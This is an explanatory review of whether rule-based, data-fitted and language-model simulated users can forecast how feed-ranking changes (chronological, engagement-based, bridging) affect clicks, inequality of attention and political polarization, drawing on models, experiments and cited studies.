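# Can Simulated Users Predict the Social Effects of Changes to Ranking Algorithms?

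## What is a simulated user, and what is it asked to predict?

A simulated user is a computer model that stands in for a person on an online platform. It receives a feed of posts and produces a response, which may be a click, a reply, a new post, or a shift in opinion. Researchers connect many simulated users to a ranking algorithm, which selects and orders the posts in a feed, then change the algorithm and observe what the simulated users do. They hope to learn how the same change would affect real people, especially whether it would make them more or less politically polarized.

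### How ranking works

A platform holds far more posts than anyone will read, so the order matters a great deal. In 2016, Instagram users saw only about 30% of the posts that had qualified for their feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The essay describes the usual ranking steps. A fast, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or linger on each one. The platform combines those estimates into one score per post, sorts by score, and makes final adjustments, such as preventing a single author from filling the screen.

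Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe this sequence at LinkedIn, and xAI's *X algorithm*, the published code behind the "For You" feed on X, has the same shape. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,P(k\mid u,i)$$

Here $P(k\mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $k$ on post $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives to that action. Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a political jibe has a 4% chance of each. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the jibe 0.08, so the photo ranks first. If the company raises the weight of a reply to 10, the photo scores 0.20 and the jibe 0.44, so the jibe ranks first. A change to the ranking algorithm can therefore be as small as a change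 to one weight.

All of this is engagement-based ranking. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without using the predictions. On a platform like X, which mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers, switching to a chronological feed therefore changes both the order of the posts and the pool they come from.

Bridging-based ranking also scores posts, but it gives weight to approval from both sides of a divide. *Bridging Systems* (2023) contrasts this with engagement-based ranking, where a post rises in a user's feed when similar users like it, whatever dissimilar users think. *Birdwatch* (2022) applied bridging to notes that Twitter users wrote to correct misleading posts. In surveys, people of differing politics found notes selected this way more helpful than those selected by a non-bridging method.

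The label also covers a second method, which ranks posts by their text, regardless of who approves of them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on people using Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking moved posts up according to automated scores for traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model rated as valuable to both the average Republican and the average Democrat. The two methods can rank the same post differently, since a compassionate post may still please only one party.

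### Bubbles and polarization

An echo chamber is an enclosed media space in which people hear their own side's messages amplified and rarely hear them rebutted. People can end up in one for any reason, including by choice. A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced by personalized ranking, which mostly shows users content that matches their existing views, without any active choice on their part. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, emphasizes this difference. It also notes that data from one platform cannot show that someone is in an echo chamber, because a person with a one-sided Twitter feed may watch the BBC every evening.

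The review estimated that 6 to 8% of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers, and it found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Search engines and social media generally led to slightly more diverse news use. These findings are probably some reason to doubt simulations in which filter bubbles form easily.

Polarization can be ideological or affective. Ideological polarization is how much people disagree about political issues. Affective polarization is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Two people from different parties can agree on taxes and immigration and still distrust each other.

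Surveys measure the affective kind by asking people to rate each party on a feeling thermometer, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and subtracting the other party's rating from their own party's. According to the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*, American partisans in 1978 gave their own party an average of 70.7 and the other party 48.0, a gap of 22.7 degrees. In 2024 the averages were 70.1 and 20.6, a gap of 49.5. The gap grew by about 0.6 degrees a year, entirely because ratings of the other party fell.

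Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that people rate the opposing party 6 to 8 points lower when they fill in the survey themselves than when they talk to an interviewer. The 2024 average was 26 in interviews alone, so some of the apparent widening comes from how people were surveyed. A low rating also doesn't amount to hatred, and respondents asked about "the Democratic Party" may be thinking of its leaders rather than their neighbours.

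### Kinds of simulated user

The oldest kind of simulated user is the rule-based agent, which follows explicit equations or if-then rules. A typical one has an opinion, represented by a number between −1 and 1, and a rule for how it is influenced. For example, reading a post might move the agent's opinion slightly towards the post's position if the two were already close. Early examples include Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which agents with only a mild preference about their neighbours end up in a segregated city. *SocioVerse2* (2026) uses this model as a benchmark. Anyone can read the rules and trace a surprising result back to the rule that caused it. However, *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) notes that simple rules miss much of the variety and adaptability of real behaviour.

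A second approach fits a statistical model to records of what people clicked or bought. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, did this for online shopping with the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. At each step a simulated shopper either takes an item from the recommender's list, with a fixed probability, or chooses independently from a set $C$ of other available items. The chance of independently choosing item $i$ is

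$$P(i)=\frac{e^{V_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in C}e^{V_j/\tau}}$$

where $V_i$ is the item's estimated appeal to that shopper and $\tau$ sets how strictly appeal governs the choice. With $\tau$ near zero the shopper always takes the most appealing item, and with a very large $\tau$ the choice is random. The program periodically retrains the recommender on the simulated purchases and carries on. In this model recommendations broadened what each shopper bought while concentrating total sales on fewer items.

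A model fitted to data still contains the modeller's guesses. Barlacchi and colleagues fixed the proportions of the independent choice set by hand, at 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the shopper's own history and 20% unfamiliar items. A more basic limit is that the model does not represent opinions. A simulated user fitted only to clicks can forecast clicks, but to predict polarization, a researcher has to add a rule for how reading changes opinions.

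LLM agents, the newest kind, take their choices and their words from a large language model. In the set-up that *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes, the researcher writes a persona in ordinary language (for example, a 35-year-old conservative from Texas) and lists the permitted actions. At each turn, a program gives the language model the persona, a memory of earlier events and the current posts in the feed, and the model returns an action, such as writing a reply. The program carries out the action, and the reply can then appear in other agents' feeds. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) surveys synthetic platforms that work this way, with agents that post, repost and follow one another.

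The language model generates a Texan conservative's reaction to a story about taxes from patterns in its training text, so nobody has to write a rule for it, but there is also no written rule to inspect. Barolo lists known distortions in models trained to be helpful assistants, which tend to drift towards consensus, lean left and understate the differences within social groups. Running a large model for every member of a large population is also expensive, and in one of its test cases *SocioVerse2* uses language models only for a core of users and rules for the ordinary ones.

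Automated audit accounts, or sock puppets, are easy to confuse with all of these, and *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) even calls them simulated users. An auditor writes a script that operates an account on the real platform and records what the real algorithm shows it. For *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 such accounts on X during the 2024 US election and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from the posts that X showed to non-followers.

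An audit tests a real algorithm with a dummy user, whereas a simulation studies the simulated user and usually replaces the algorithm with the researcher's own imitation. Auditors don't need the platform's cooperation, but *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that they must still assume how a person would behave. An audit can show what an algorithm delivers but not how that affects people, because the audit account has no feelings towards Republicans or Democrats for the feed to change. Having a language model operate the account, as in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), may make the clicking more lifelike without removing this limitation.

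### What there is to predict

The target of a forecast is a treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome that a change causes, compared with no change. The comparison is needed because outcomes also change for other reasons. As an invented example, suppose that during an election campaign the thermometer gap widens from 50 to 51 degrees among people with a new ranking, and from 50 to 52.5 among people who kept the old one. Both groups became more polarized, but the treatment effect is −1.5 degrees. If people were assigned to the feeds at random, the new ranking probably caused the difference. Platforms constantly run such comparisons, called A/B tests. Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn's new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%.

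A simulation produces the same kind of number when a researcher runs it once with each algorithm and subtracts. It doesn't need to predict each individual correctly, and the platforms themselves mostly can't. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and the power of recommendation systems lies in their accuracy over large numbers of people. Some errors also cancel in the subtraction. A simulated population that is ten degrees too warm towards the other party could still yield the correct difference if warmer people respond to the change as colder people do, though that assumption may well be false.

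A simulated user may be asked to predict three kinds of outcome: what people see, what they do, and what they come to think or feel. Predicting what they see requires the least psychology. A researcher can re-run the ranking on stored posts and count what appears, and needs a model of the user only because later feeds depend on earlier clicks. Predicting what people do requires a model of behaviour, for which platforms have enormous logs. Predicting what they think or feel requires a model of how reading changes minds, and there is little data on that. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, a browser extension recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million likes, shares and similar actions, but the final survey, which asked about their feelings, received only 3,739 responses.

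Correct predictions at one level, such as time spent on a platform, don't show that a simulated user can predict outcomes at the next, such as feelings. Averaged over the five new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, equivalent to roughly two and a half years of its long-run widening. The study found no effect on well-being or news knowledge.

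The effect of a new feed also depends on how many people get it. A field experiment usually changes the feeds of a small share of users, while the people who write the posts carry on as before. If a platform changes everyone's feed, writers notice what now gains attention and adjust. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of American politicians who became less civil because incivility drew more attention. Treated users may also affect their untreated contacts, which researchers call spillover. A post's reach can also change abruptly as the feed changes. In a toy simulation from the same essay, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post in their feeds barely changed how far it spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold.

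Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if platforms adopted them outright, but they could not measure this. In a simulation, researchers can switch every agent to the new feed as easily as a few. The simulated effect of switching everyone can therefore differ from the measured effect of switching a few thousand volunteers, even if both are correct.

### Why simulate at all

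Stray and colleagues took six months to test five rankings. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 made it into the final sample, and the extension could not change the phone apps. Once a simulation exists, testing a sixth ranking takes another run of the program. It is also hard to justify testing a feed on people when it might make them hostile or miserable, and Barolo lists the risk of harm alongside legal and practical obstacles. Outsiders often have no way to alter a platform's algorithm. Barlacchi and colleagues add that experiments on live platforms tend to be short and hard to reproduce, whereas a simulation can cover years of simulated time and be repeated exactly.

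*Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) arranges the methods on a line from recorded data to full simulation. Methods closer to full simulation give the researcher more control over the conditions but are less faithful to observed behaviour. Ekstrand recommends re-running a simulation under different assumptions and treating a result as tentative if modest changes to them alter it a lot. This is good practice, but a result can hold under every assumption the researcher thought to vary and still be wrong about people.

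Forecasts can be judged on whether they get the sign, size and order of the effects right. Suppose three new rankings would change the thermometer gap by −1.5, −0.5 and 0 degrees, and a simulation predicts −6, −2 and −1. The simulation puts the rankings in the right order but greatly overstates their effects, and it predicts a benefit from one that does nothing. A platform could use it to choose the best of the three, but not to decide whether less polarization is worth the lost visits, because that decision depends on the size of the effect. Modellers say a simulation has operational validity when its outputs are accurate enough for a stated purpose. The accuracy needed here can be high, since the effects may be small. If a ranking would really narrow the gap by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, an error of two degrees is enough to make the simulation predict harm.

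## Why do rule-based simulations produce filter bubbles and polarization?

Rule-based simulations produce polarization when the modeller gives the agents a rule that can drive their opinions apart. The simplest rule, averaging, mostly can't. Under averaging, an agent that reads some posts moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and the opinions in the posts. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that repeated averaging never increases disagreement between connected agents, even if agents hear almost entirely from others like themselves. They measured disagreement by squaring the difference of opinion between each connected pair, weighting it by the strength of the connection and adding up. (If every pair counts, connected or not, averaging can increase the total on some networks, so the result depends somewhat on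 the measure.)

When agents average their opinions with those of their neighbours, everyone in a well-connected network eventually reaches the same opinion, as Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) point out in *Polarization on Social Media*. A filter bubble can slow this convergence, but it can't push the agents to opposite extremes. Real populations keep disagreeing, so modellers have tried other rules.

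### Rules that keep opinions apart

In a bounded confidence model, agents ignore opinions that are too far from their own. Deffuant and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2000. Two agents, $i$ and $j$, meet at random, and agent $i$ updates its opinion $x_i$ as follows:

$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + m\,(x_j-x_i) & \text{if } |x_j-x_i|<d\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Agent $j$ does the same with the roles swapped. The multiplier $m$ sets how far an agent moves, and $d$ is the threshold. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, the two agents hold 0.3 and 0.6, and $m$ is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, each agent moves by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and they meet at 0.45. If the threshold is 0.2, neither moves.

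With a large population, the threshold $d$ determines how many clusters of opinion remain. *Persuasion dynamics* reports a single cluster when $d$ is above about 0.3 and several large clusters when it is lower. The population can split in this way, but no one in such a model moves beyond the most extreme opinion already present. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), calls such a split fragmentation and treats it separately from polarization, but notes that other researchers count it as a kind of polarization. Two simulations that both report "polarization" may therefore have found different things.

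Biased assimilation does make agents more extreme. The idea comes from a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, in which people with opposing views looked at the same inconclusive evidence and came away with more extreme opinions than before. They accepted the evidence that suited them and picked holes in the rest. Dandekar and colleagues turned this into a formula. For one agent with opinion $x$, reading a feed whose average opinion is $s$, the new opinion is

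$$x' = \frac{w\,x + x^{b}s}{w + x^{b}s + (1-x)^{b}(1-s)}$$

where $w$ is the weight the agent puts on its own opinion and $b$ is its bias. With $b=0$ this is ordinary averaging. Take an agent at 0.7 with $w=1$ and a perfectly balanced feed, $s=0.5$. If $b=0$, the agent moves to 0.60. If $b=2$, it moves to 0.73, away from the middle, even though half of what it read was on the other side.

When $b$ is greater than 1, the formula has a tipping point. Agents above it drift towards 1, and agents below it drift towards 0. For $b=2$ and a balanced feed, the tipping point is 0.5. If the feed leans towards 0, with $s=0.3$, the tipping point rises to 0.7, so an agent at 0.8 still becomes more extreme while reading mostly opposing content. In a network where agents have more connections within their own group than outside it, Dandekar and colleagues found polarization whenever $b$ was at least 1, and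 consensus or lasting disagreement when $b$ was lower.

Repulsion is more direct. An agent that meets a sufficiently distant opinion moves away from it. *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015) describes versions of bounded confidence with a second, higher threshold, beyond which agents repel each other. Keijzer and colleagues use a smooth version that covers averaging and repulsion in one equation:

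$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha\,\bigl(1-\gamma\,|x_j-x_i|\bigr)(x_j-x_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the persuasiveness of the post and $\gamma$ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. If $\gamma$ is 0, the reader moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and the post's. If $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, distant posts still attract the reader, but less than in proportion to their distance. If $\gamma$ is above 1, posts further away than $1/\gamma$ repel the reader, because the bracket becomes negative. The program clips the result to between 0 and 1.

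### The same ranking change with opposite effects

Suppose the old ranking shows the agents at 0.3 and 0.6 only posts that match their own opinions, so neither moves and the gap stays at 0.3. A new ranking shows each agent one post by the other. Under repulsion, an agent whose opinion differs from the post's by more than the threshold moves the same distance as before, but away from the post.

| Influence rule | Opinions afterwards | Gap | Effect of the new ranking |
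|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence, threshold 0.4 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Bounded confidence, threshold 0.2 | 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.2, repulsion beyond it | 0.15 and 0.75 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The ranking change is the same in all three rows, but it removes the disagreement, does nothing or doubles it depending on which rule about readers the modeller chose. Such a simulation can therefore predict the wrong sign for an effect even if it represents the ranking algorithm perfectly.

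The reversal also happens in larger simulations. Keijzer and colleagues gave 50 agents random opinions and let each one hear only from the agents most similar to it. Widening this circle amounts to weakening personalization. In narrow circles, the distance at which repulsion began made little difference unless it was very short. When agents could hear from about 80% of the others, they reached consensus if only very distant opinions repelled them, but split into two groups at opposite ends of the scale if moderately distant opinions did. A model that assumes strong repulsion will therefore show filter bubbles protecting people from polarization, while one that doesn't will show that weakening filter bubbles reduces it.

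Modellers also choose the starting opinions. *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017) notes that most studies of the Deffuant model spread them evenly over the scale. According to Starnini and colleagues, however, European survey answers on political topics often have five peaks, with one in the centre, one at each extreme and one between the centre and each extreme. These distributions vary less from year to year than between countries or topics. They rarely come close to the end states that many simulations reach, which are consensus or two equal camps at the extremes.

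### The feedback loop between clicks and rankings

None of these rules determines where the posts come from. In the simulations that produce filter bubbles, the ranking algorithm learns from what agents click. If an agent slightly prefers left-wing posts, it clicks on a few more of them, and the algorithm shows it more left-wing posts. The agent then has fewer chances to click on anything else. The feed can narrow a great deal without any change in the agent's opinion.

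Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024), in *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, kept opinions fixed for this reason. They simulated a network of about 173,000 agents, some of whom had a certain trait, and tested five feeds on 5,599 of them. An agent had a 20% chance of liking a post from an agent who matched it on the trait, and a 5% chance of liking any other post. Two neural-network rankers trained on those likes showed agents too few posts from agents with the trait, and concentrated attention on fewer accounts than a random or chronological feed did. Bartley and colleagues assumed the 20% and 5% rates, choosing them so that each active agent would give at least one like per simulated hour.

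Earlier models of the feedback loop generally predicted harmful effects. Barlacchi and colleagues summarize several of these models. Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that the loop narrows what users see and reduces diversity across the whole system, a process often called a degenerate feedback loop. Chaney and colleagues (2018) found that small initial biases grow into large imbalances as users and the algorithm adapt to each other. In other simulations, repeated recommendations made users behave more alike.

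These conclusions are less consistent than they seem. Homogenization means that users become more similar, while a filter bubble is supposed to make them more different, at least across political lines. Both can happen at once if users become more alike within each group, but a simulation that measures only one won't show the other. In Barlacchi and colleagues' shopping simulation, some recommenders made customers more alike and others preserved their differences. They also cite work by Zeng and colleagues (2020) in which changing the formula for how users choose significantly altered the predicted diversity. Dandekar and colleagues had similarly found that, of three simple recommenders they analysed, one always polarized opinion, while the other two did so only if the users were biased.

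*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommender systems, online information spread and opinion dynamics. Twelve of the 15 teams had written their own software. Each study of filter bubbles defined and measured them differently, and simulations of echo chambers had produced conflicting results. When two studies disagree, it is hard to tell whether their assumptions differ or one program has a bug.

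T-RECS is a free Python package that supplies common parts for these simulations: users, items, content creators and a choice of ranking algorithms. A researcher can swap one part, keep the rest the same and rerun the simulation to see whether the conclusion changes. To demonstrate it, Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt two earlier simulations. This is a sensible way to find out why two models disagree, but it doesn't show which one describes people's behavior more accurately.

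### A popularity model tested on people

In October 2025, a team in Barcelona published a model of the feedback loop and then ran the loop with human participants. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, gave each user and each news article a political stance from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). Users arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of ten articles and click on one. A user with stance $s_u$ clicks on article $n$, which has stance $s_n$ and sits at position $r_n$, with probability

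$$P(n)=\frac{\beta^{\,10-r_n}\;C_{s_n,s_u}}{\sum_{k}\beta^{\,10-r_k}\;C_{s_k,s_u}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly users favour articles near the top of the list, and $C$ is a table of how strongly users of each stance favour articles of each stance. After clicking, the user may also "highlight" the article, meaning like or share it, with a probability that depends on the user's stance and the article's.

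The ranking sorts articles by popularity, and there are separate popularity scores for left, centre and right users. Each click raises the article's score in group $g$ by

$$\Delta p_n^{\,g}=(1+\eta h)\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the user belongs to } g\\ 1-\lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is 1 if the user highlighted the article and 0 if not. The platform controls $\eta$, the reward for likes and shares, and $\lambda$, the degree of personalization. With both at zero, every click counts once and everybody sees the same list. With $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=100$, a right-wing user's click plus a like adds 101 points to the article's score on the right-wing list and nothing on the left-wing list, while a click without a like adds one point on the right.

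To calibrate the model, D'Ignazi and colleagues paid 432 Americans to use a mock news page with randomly ordered articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. They estimated $\beta$ at 1.09, which makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to attract a click as an identical one in tenth place. Compared with chance, centrists chose centrist articles about twice as often, and users at the extremes chose articles matching their stance about 1.5 times as often. Users on the far left highlighted about 50% of the time and those on the far right 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

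These modest tendencies are enough to start the loop. Extreme users give more likes, so the articles they prefer gain points faster. Personalization stops users on the other side from cancelling this out. Moderates on the same side then find more extreme articles near the top of their list, and click on some of them partly because of their position. In the simulations, raising either $\eta$ or $\lambda$ made clicks more extreme and increased the distance between what left and right users clicked on, though personalization had the larger effect.

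For the test, 1,534 new participants used pages on which the ranking updated after each person's visit. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared the plain version with the extreme one ($\lambda=1$, $\eta=100$). They ran each version three times per topic, with about 253 visits per run. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, though the increase for climate change was not statistically significant. The distance between left and right clicks grew on every topic except gender. Both left and right users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side. On the right-wing list, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

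The simulation got the direction of these changes mostly right. It also predicted which topics would have the most extreme and most divided clicks, and that the ranking would affect the vaccination page most. Most rule-based models have never been tested this way. However, D'Ignazi and colleagues judge the fit qualitatively and say that they did not design the simulations for quantitative prediction. They tested only two of the four combinations they had simulated, so the finding that personalization matters more than likes rests on the simulation alone. In their significance tests, they also treat clicks as independent, although clicks in the same run depend on the same evolving list. With three runs per condition, the results are probably less certain than the tests indicate.

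The test was also fairly easy. The participants came from the same online panel as the people used for calibration and used the same kind of page. They had to click on exactly one article, whereas a real user can scroll past all ten or close the app. The $\eta=100$ setting is also drastic. The model has no rule for changing opinions, so its "polarization" is only a difference in what people click on.

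### Which influence rule do people follow?

The best-known evidence for repulsion comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without revealing what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing political side. Participants answered ten policy questions before and after the month, and their answers were scored on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

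Republicans who received the offer, including those who declined it, became more conservative by 0.12 points on average. Among those who followed the account and answered every question about its tweets correctly, the estimated effect was 0.60 points, but that group included only 53 Republicans. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This is some support for repulsion, at least in one party. But a shift of 0.12 points after roughly 720 retweets is only 2% of the scale, and even 0.60 points is only 10%. In the worked example above, an agent moved by 15% of the scale after a single post. A symmetrical rule also doesn't explain why Democrats barely reacted. Bail and colleagues say they could not identify the mechanism. The Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from elites, who tend to be more polarized than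 ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues also paid people to read posts they might otherwise have ignored.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports a later field experiment in which two months of exposure to news from the opposing side on Facebook reduced affective polarization. This doesn't strictly contradict the result from Bail and colleagues, who measured positions on policy, because the Facebook experiment measured feelings about parties. The two experiments also used different sources, and the Facebook one used news outlets. A simulation with a single opinion number per agent can't represent a person who becomes both more conservative and warmer towards Democrats.

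Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of distance better. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, asked 89 Dutch students for their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, showed them another person's opinion on the same issue and asked again. Across 617 such exchanges, students tended to move towards the other opinion, and they moved further when it was further away, by about a third of a point for each extra point of distance. This fits plain averaging but counts against repulsion, and also against bounded confidence, under which the most distant opinions should have had no effect. In a second experiment, they manipulated how much participants liked the other person, and disliking didn't produce repulsion either. However, partisans reading about abortion on their phones may respond differently from sociology students reading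 a stranger's number in a cubicle.

Other experiments reviewed by Starnini and colleagues are inconclusive. In one, people who felt closer to a peer were more likely to converge with them, as bounded confidence would suggest. In another, people most often kept their opinion, and the outcome depended on the difference in the two people's confidence, while the distance between their opinions had little effect. In an experiment in Britain, people discussed immigration on video calls. Opinions became more extreme after discussions among like-minded people, and hostility between the parties fell after mixed discussions.

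That British result suggests a further rule, which Starnini and colleagues call directional updating. Under this rule, a left-wing post moves every reader left, even one who was already further left than the post. A feed full of agreement then radicalizes people without any repulsion. Directional updating can also be hard to distinguish from repulsion in data. If someone at −0.6 reads a post at −0.2 and moves to −0.7, they may have recoiled from its moderation or found another reason to be left-wing, and these explanations imply opposite changes to the feed.

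Keijzer and colleagues went furthest in connecting such measurements to ranking. They measured the opinions of 199 Dutch Facebook users on development aid and corporate tax deals before and after the users read a short argument. Most people moved slightly towards the argument. In the fitted equation, repulsion began at about 80% of the length of the scale, so only people with nearly opposite opinions would repel each other, and the evidence for any repulsion at that distance was weak. The argument's wording, which none of the distance-based rules takes into account, mattered more. People tended to move away from arguments phrased in terms of moral values that appeal to the other side, though this effect was no longer clear a week later.

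They then put the measured values back into their simulation of 50 agents and ran it 10,000 times. Less personalization now led to less polarization, which supports those who want to reduce filter bubbles. But this forecast relies entirely on one experiment. In a second one, 272 people read posts written by earlier participants, which should resemble social media more closely, and their opinions changed no more than those of a control group. The estimates from this second experiment are too uncertain to distinguish from no influence at all. If they were accurate, repulsion would start when opinions differ by about half the length of the scale, and it would affect far more of the simulated encounters.

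## What have simulations with language-model users concluded about ranking?

Simulations with LLM agents have mostly favoured bridging-based ranking and have produced mixed results for chronological feeds. Unlike the rule-based agents above, LLM agents can react to a post's wording as well as to its distance from their own opinion. But the results depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompts.

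### One round of a simulation

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small imitation of Twitter. Each agent represents one respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. A program turns the respondent's answers into sentences about their age, income, religion, party and so on. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, which reuses the platform, explains that groups the respondent rated 90 or above on the survey's feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 to 100, go on a list of things the agent loves, and groups rated 10 or below go on a list of things it hates. A language model then adds an occupation and hobbies and writes a public biography for other agents to read.

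At each step, the program picks an agent at random and builds a feed of ten posts, five from accounts the agent follows and five widely reposted ones from strangers. It sends the language model the persona, the feed and some news headlines, with a prompt to choose what this user would do. The model may repost a message or share a headline with a comment. After a repost, the program sends the post author's biography and follower count, and the model chooses whether to follow them. The program records the answers and updates the repost counts and the follower network, which changes the feeds that later agents see. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also gives each agent a memory, which the program consults before some actions and updates after certain events.

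### Three feeds on one simulated day

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues made one of the earliest comparisons of this kind in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023). They gave 500 survey-based personas to GPT-3.5 and simulated about one day in July 2020. Each agent followed 30 others, mostly with similar politics. Agents shared news stories, then liked and commented on one another's posts.

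The first feed showed the most liked and commented-on posts from accounts the user followed. The second did the same with posts from all accounts. The third, a bridging feed, also used posts from all accounts, but ranked each one by its likes from users in the party opposing the author's.

To measure contact between the parties, Törnberg and colleagues used the E-I index:

$$EI=\frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

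Here $E$ is the number of interactions between members of different parties and $I$ is the number within a party. The index ranges from −1, when all interactions are within a party, to 1, when all are between parties. An automated tool, Perspective API, scored how rude or disrespectful the text was.

| Feed | Toxicity | E-I index, comments | E-I index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
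| Everyone | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| Everyone, with bridging | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

About 6% of comments crossed party lines on the first feed, 15% on the second and 67% on the third, the bridging feed. On the second feed, agents often replied to posts that angered them, and the replies pushed those posts higher. The bridging feed favoured subjects that cut across the parties, such as LGBTQ representation in country music.

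The result for likes is partly circular, because the bridging feed selects posts for almost the same thing that the index measures. The lower toxicity is more informative, but Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training makes it politer than real users. However, they found that toxicity on the second feed was close to the average for American tweets.

### Six changes to a simulated platform

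Larooij and Törnberg ran their platform with 500 agents for 10,000 steps, using GPT-4o-mini, and repeated each condition five times. They calculated the E-I index for follower ties and used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of attention. If $x_i$ is the number of followers of user $i$, and the $n$ users have $\bar{x}$ followers on average, the coefficient is

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

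It is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one user has them all. The same formula applies to the number of reposts each post receives. The third measure was the correlation between a user's partisan extremity (the gap between their thermometer ratings of the two parties) and their number of followers or reposts.

In the baseline, the E-I index averaged −0.84, so about 8% of ties crossed party lines. The Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts. More extreme users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09), although in one of the five runs the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.03.

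The first four of the six interventions changed only the five posts from strangers, so even the "chronological" feed still mixed posts from strangers with posts from followed accounts.

| Intervention | Most followers of one user | Most reposts of one post | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 203 | 243 | |
| Chronological: newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Much less inequality; stronger link between extremity and influence |
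| Downplay dominant: less reposted posts first | 132 | 121 | Somewhat less inequality; no measurable effect on segregation or the extremity link |
| Boost out-partisan: more posts from political opponents | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Bridging attributes: posts with empathy and reasoning first | 168 | 180 | E-I index of −0.74; much weaker extremity link; slightly more inequality |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More reposting and following; little structural change |
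| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

The chronological feed reduced inequality by breaking a feedback loop. In the baseline, a post with a few early reposts appears in more feeds and so collects more reposts. When the newest posts come first, early reposts no longer make a post more visible. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts.

To explain why extremity then mattered more, Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more sharply against an unfiltered, more neutral background. The reason may also be statistical. If popularity depends mostly on early luck, it has little to do with who wrote the post. Without that luck, the agents' taste for partisan posts can explain more of the remaining variation in popularity. The correlation between extremity and popularity could then rise even if extreme users' lead over moderates in followers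 shrank.

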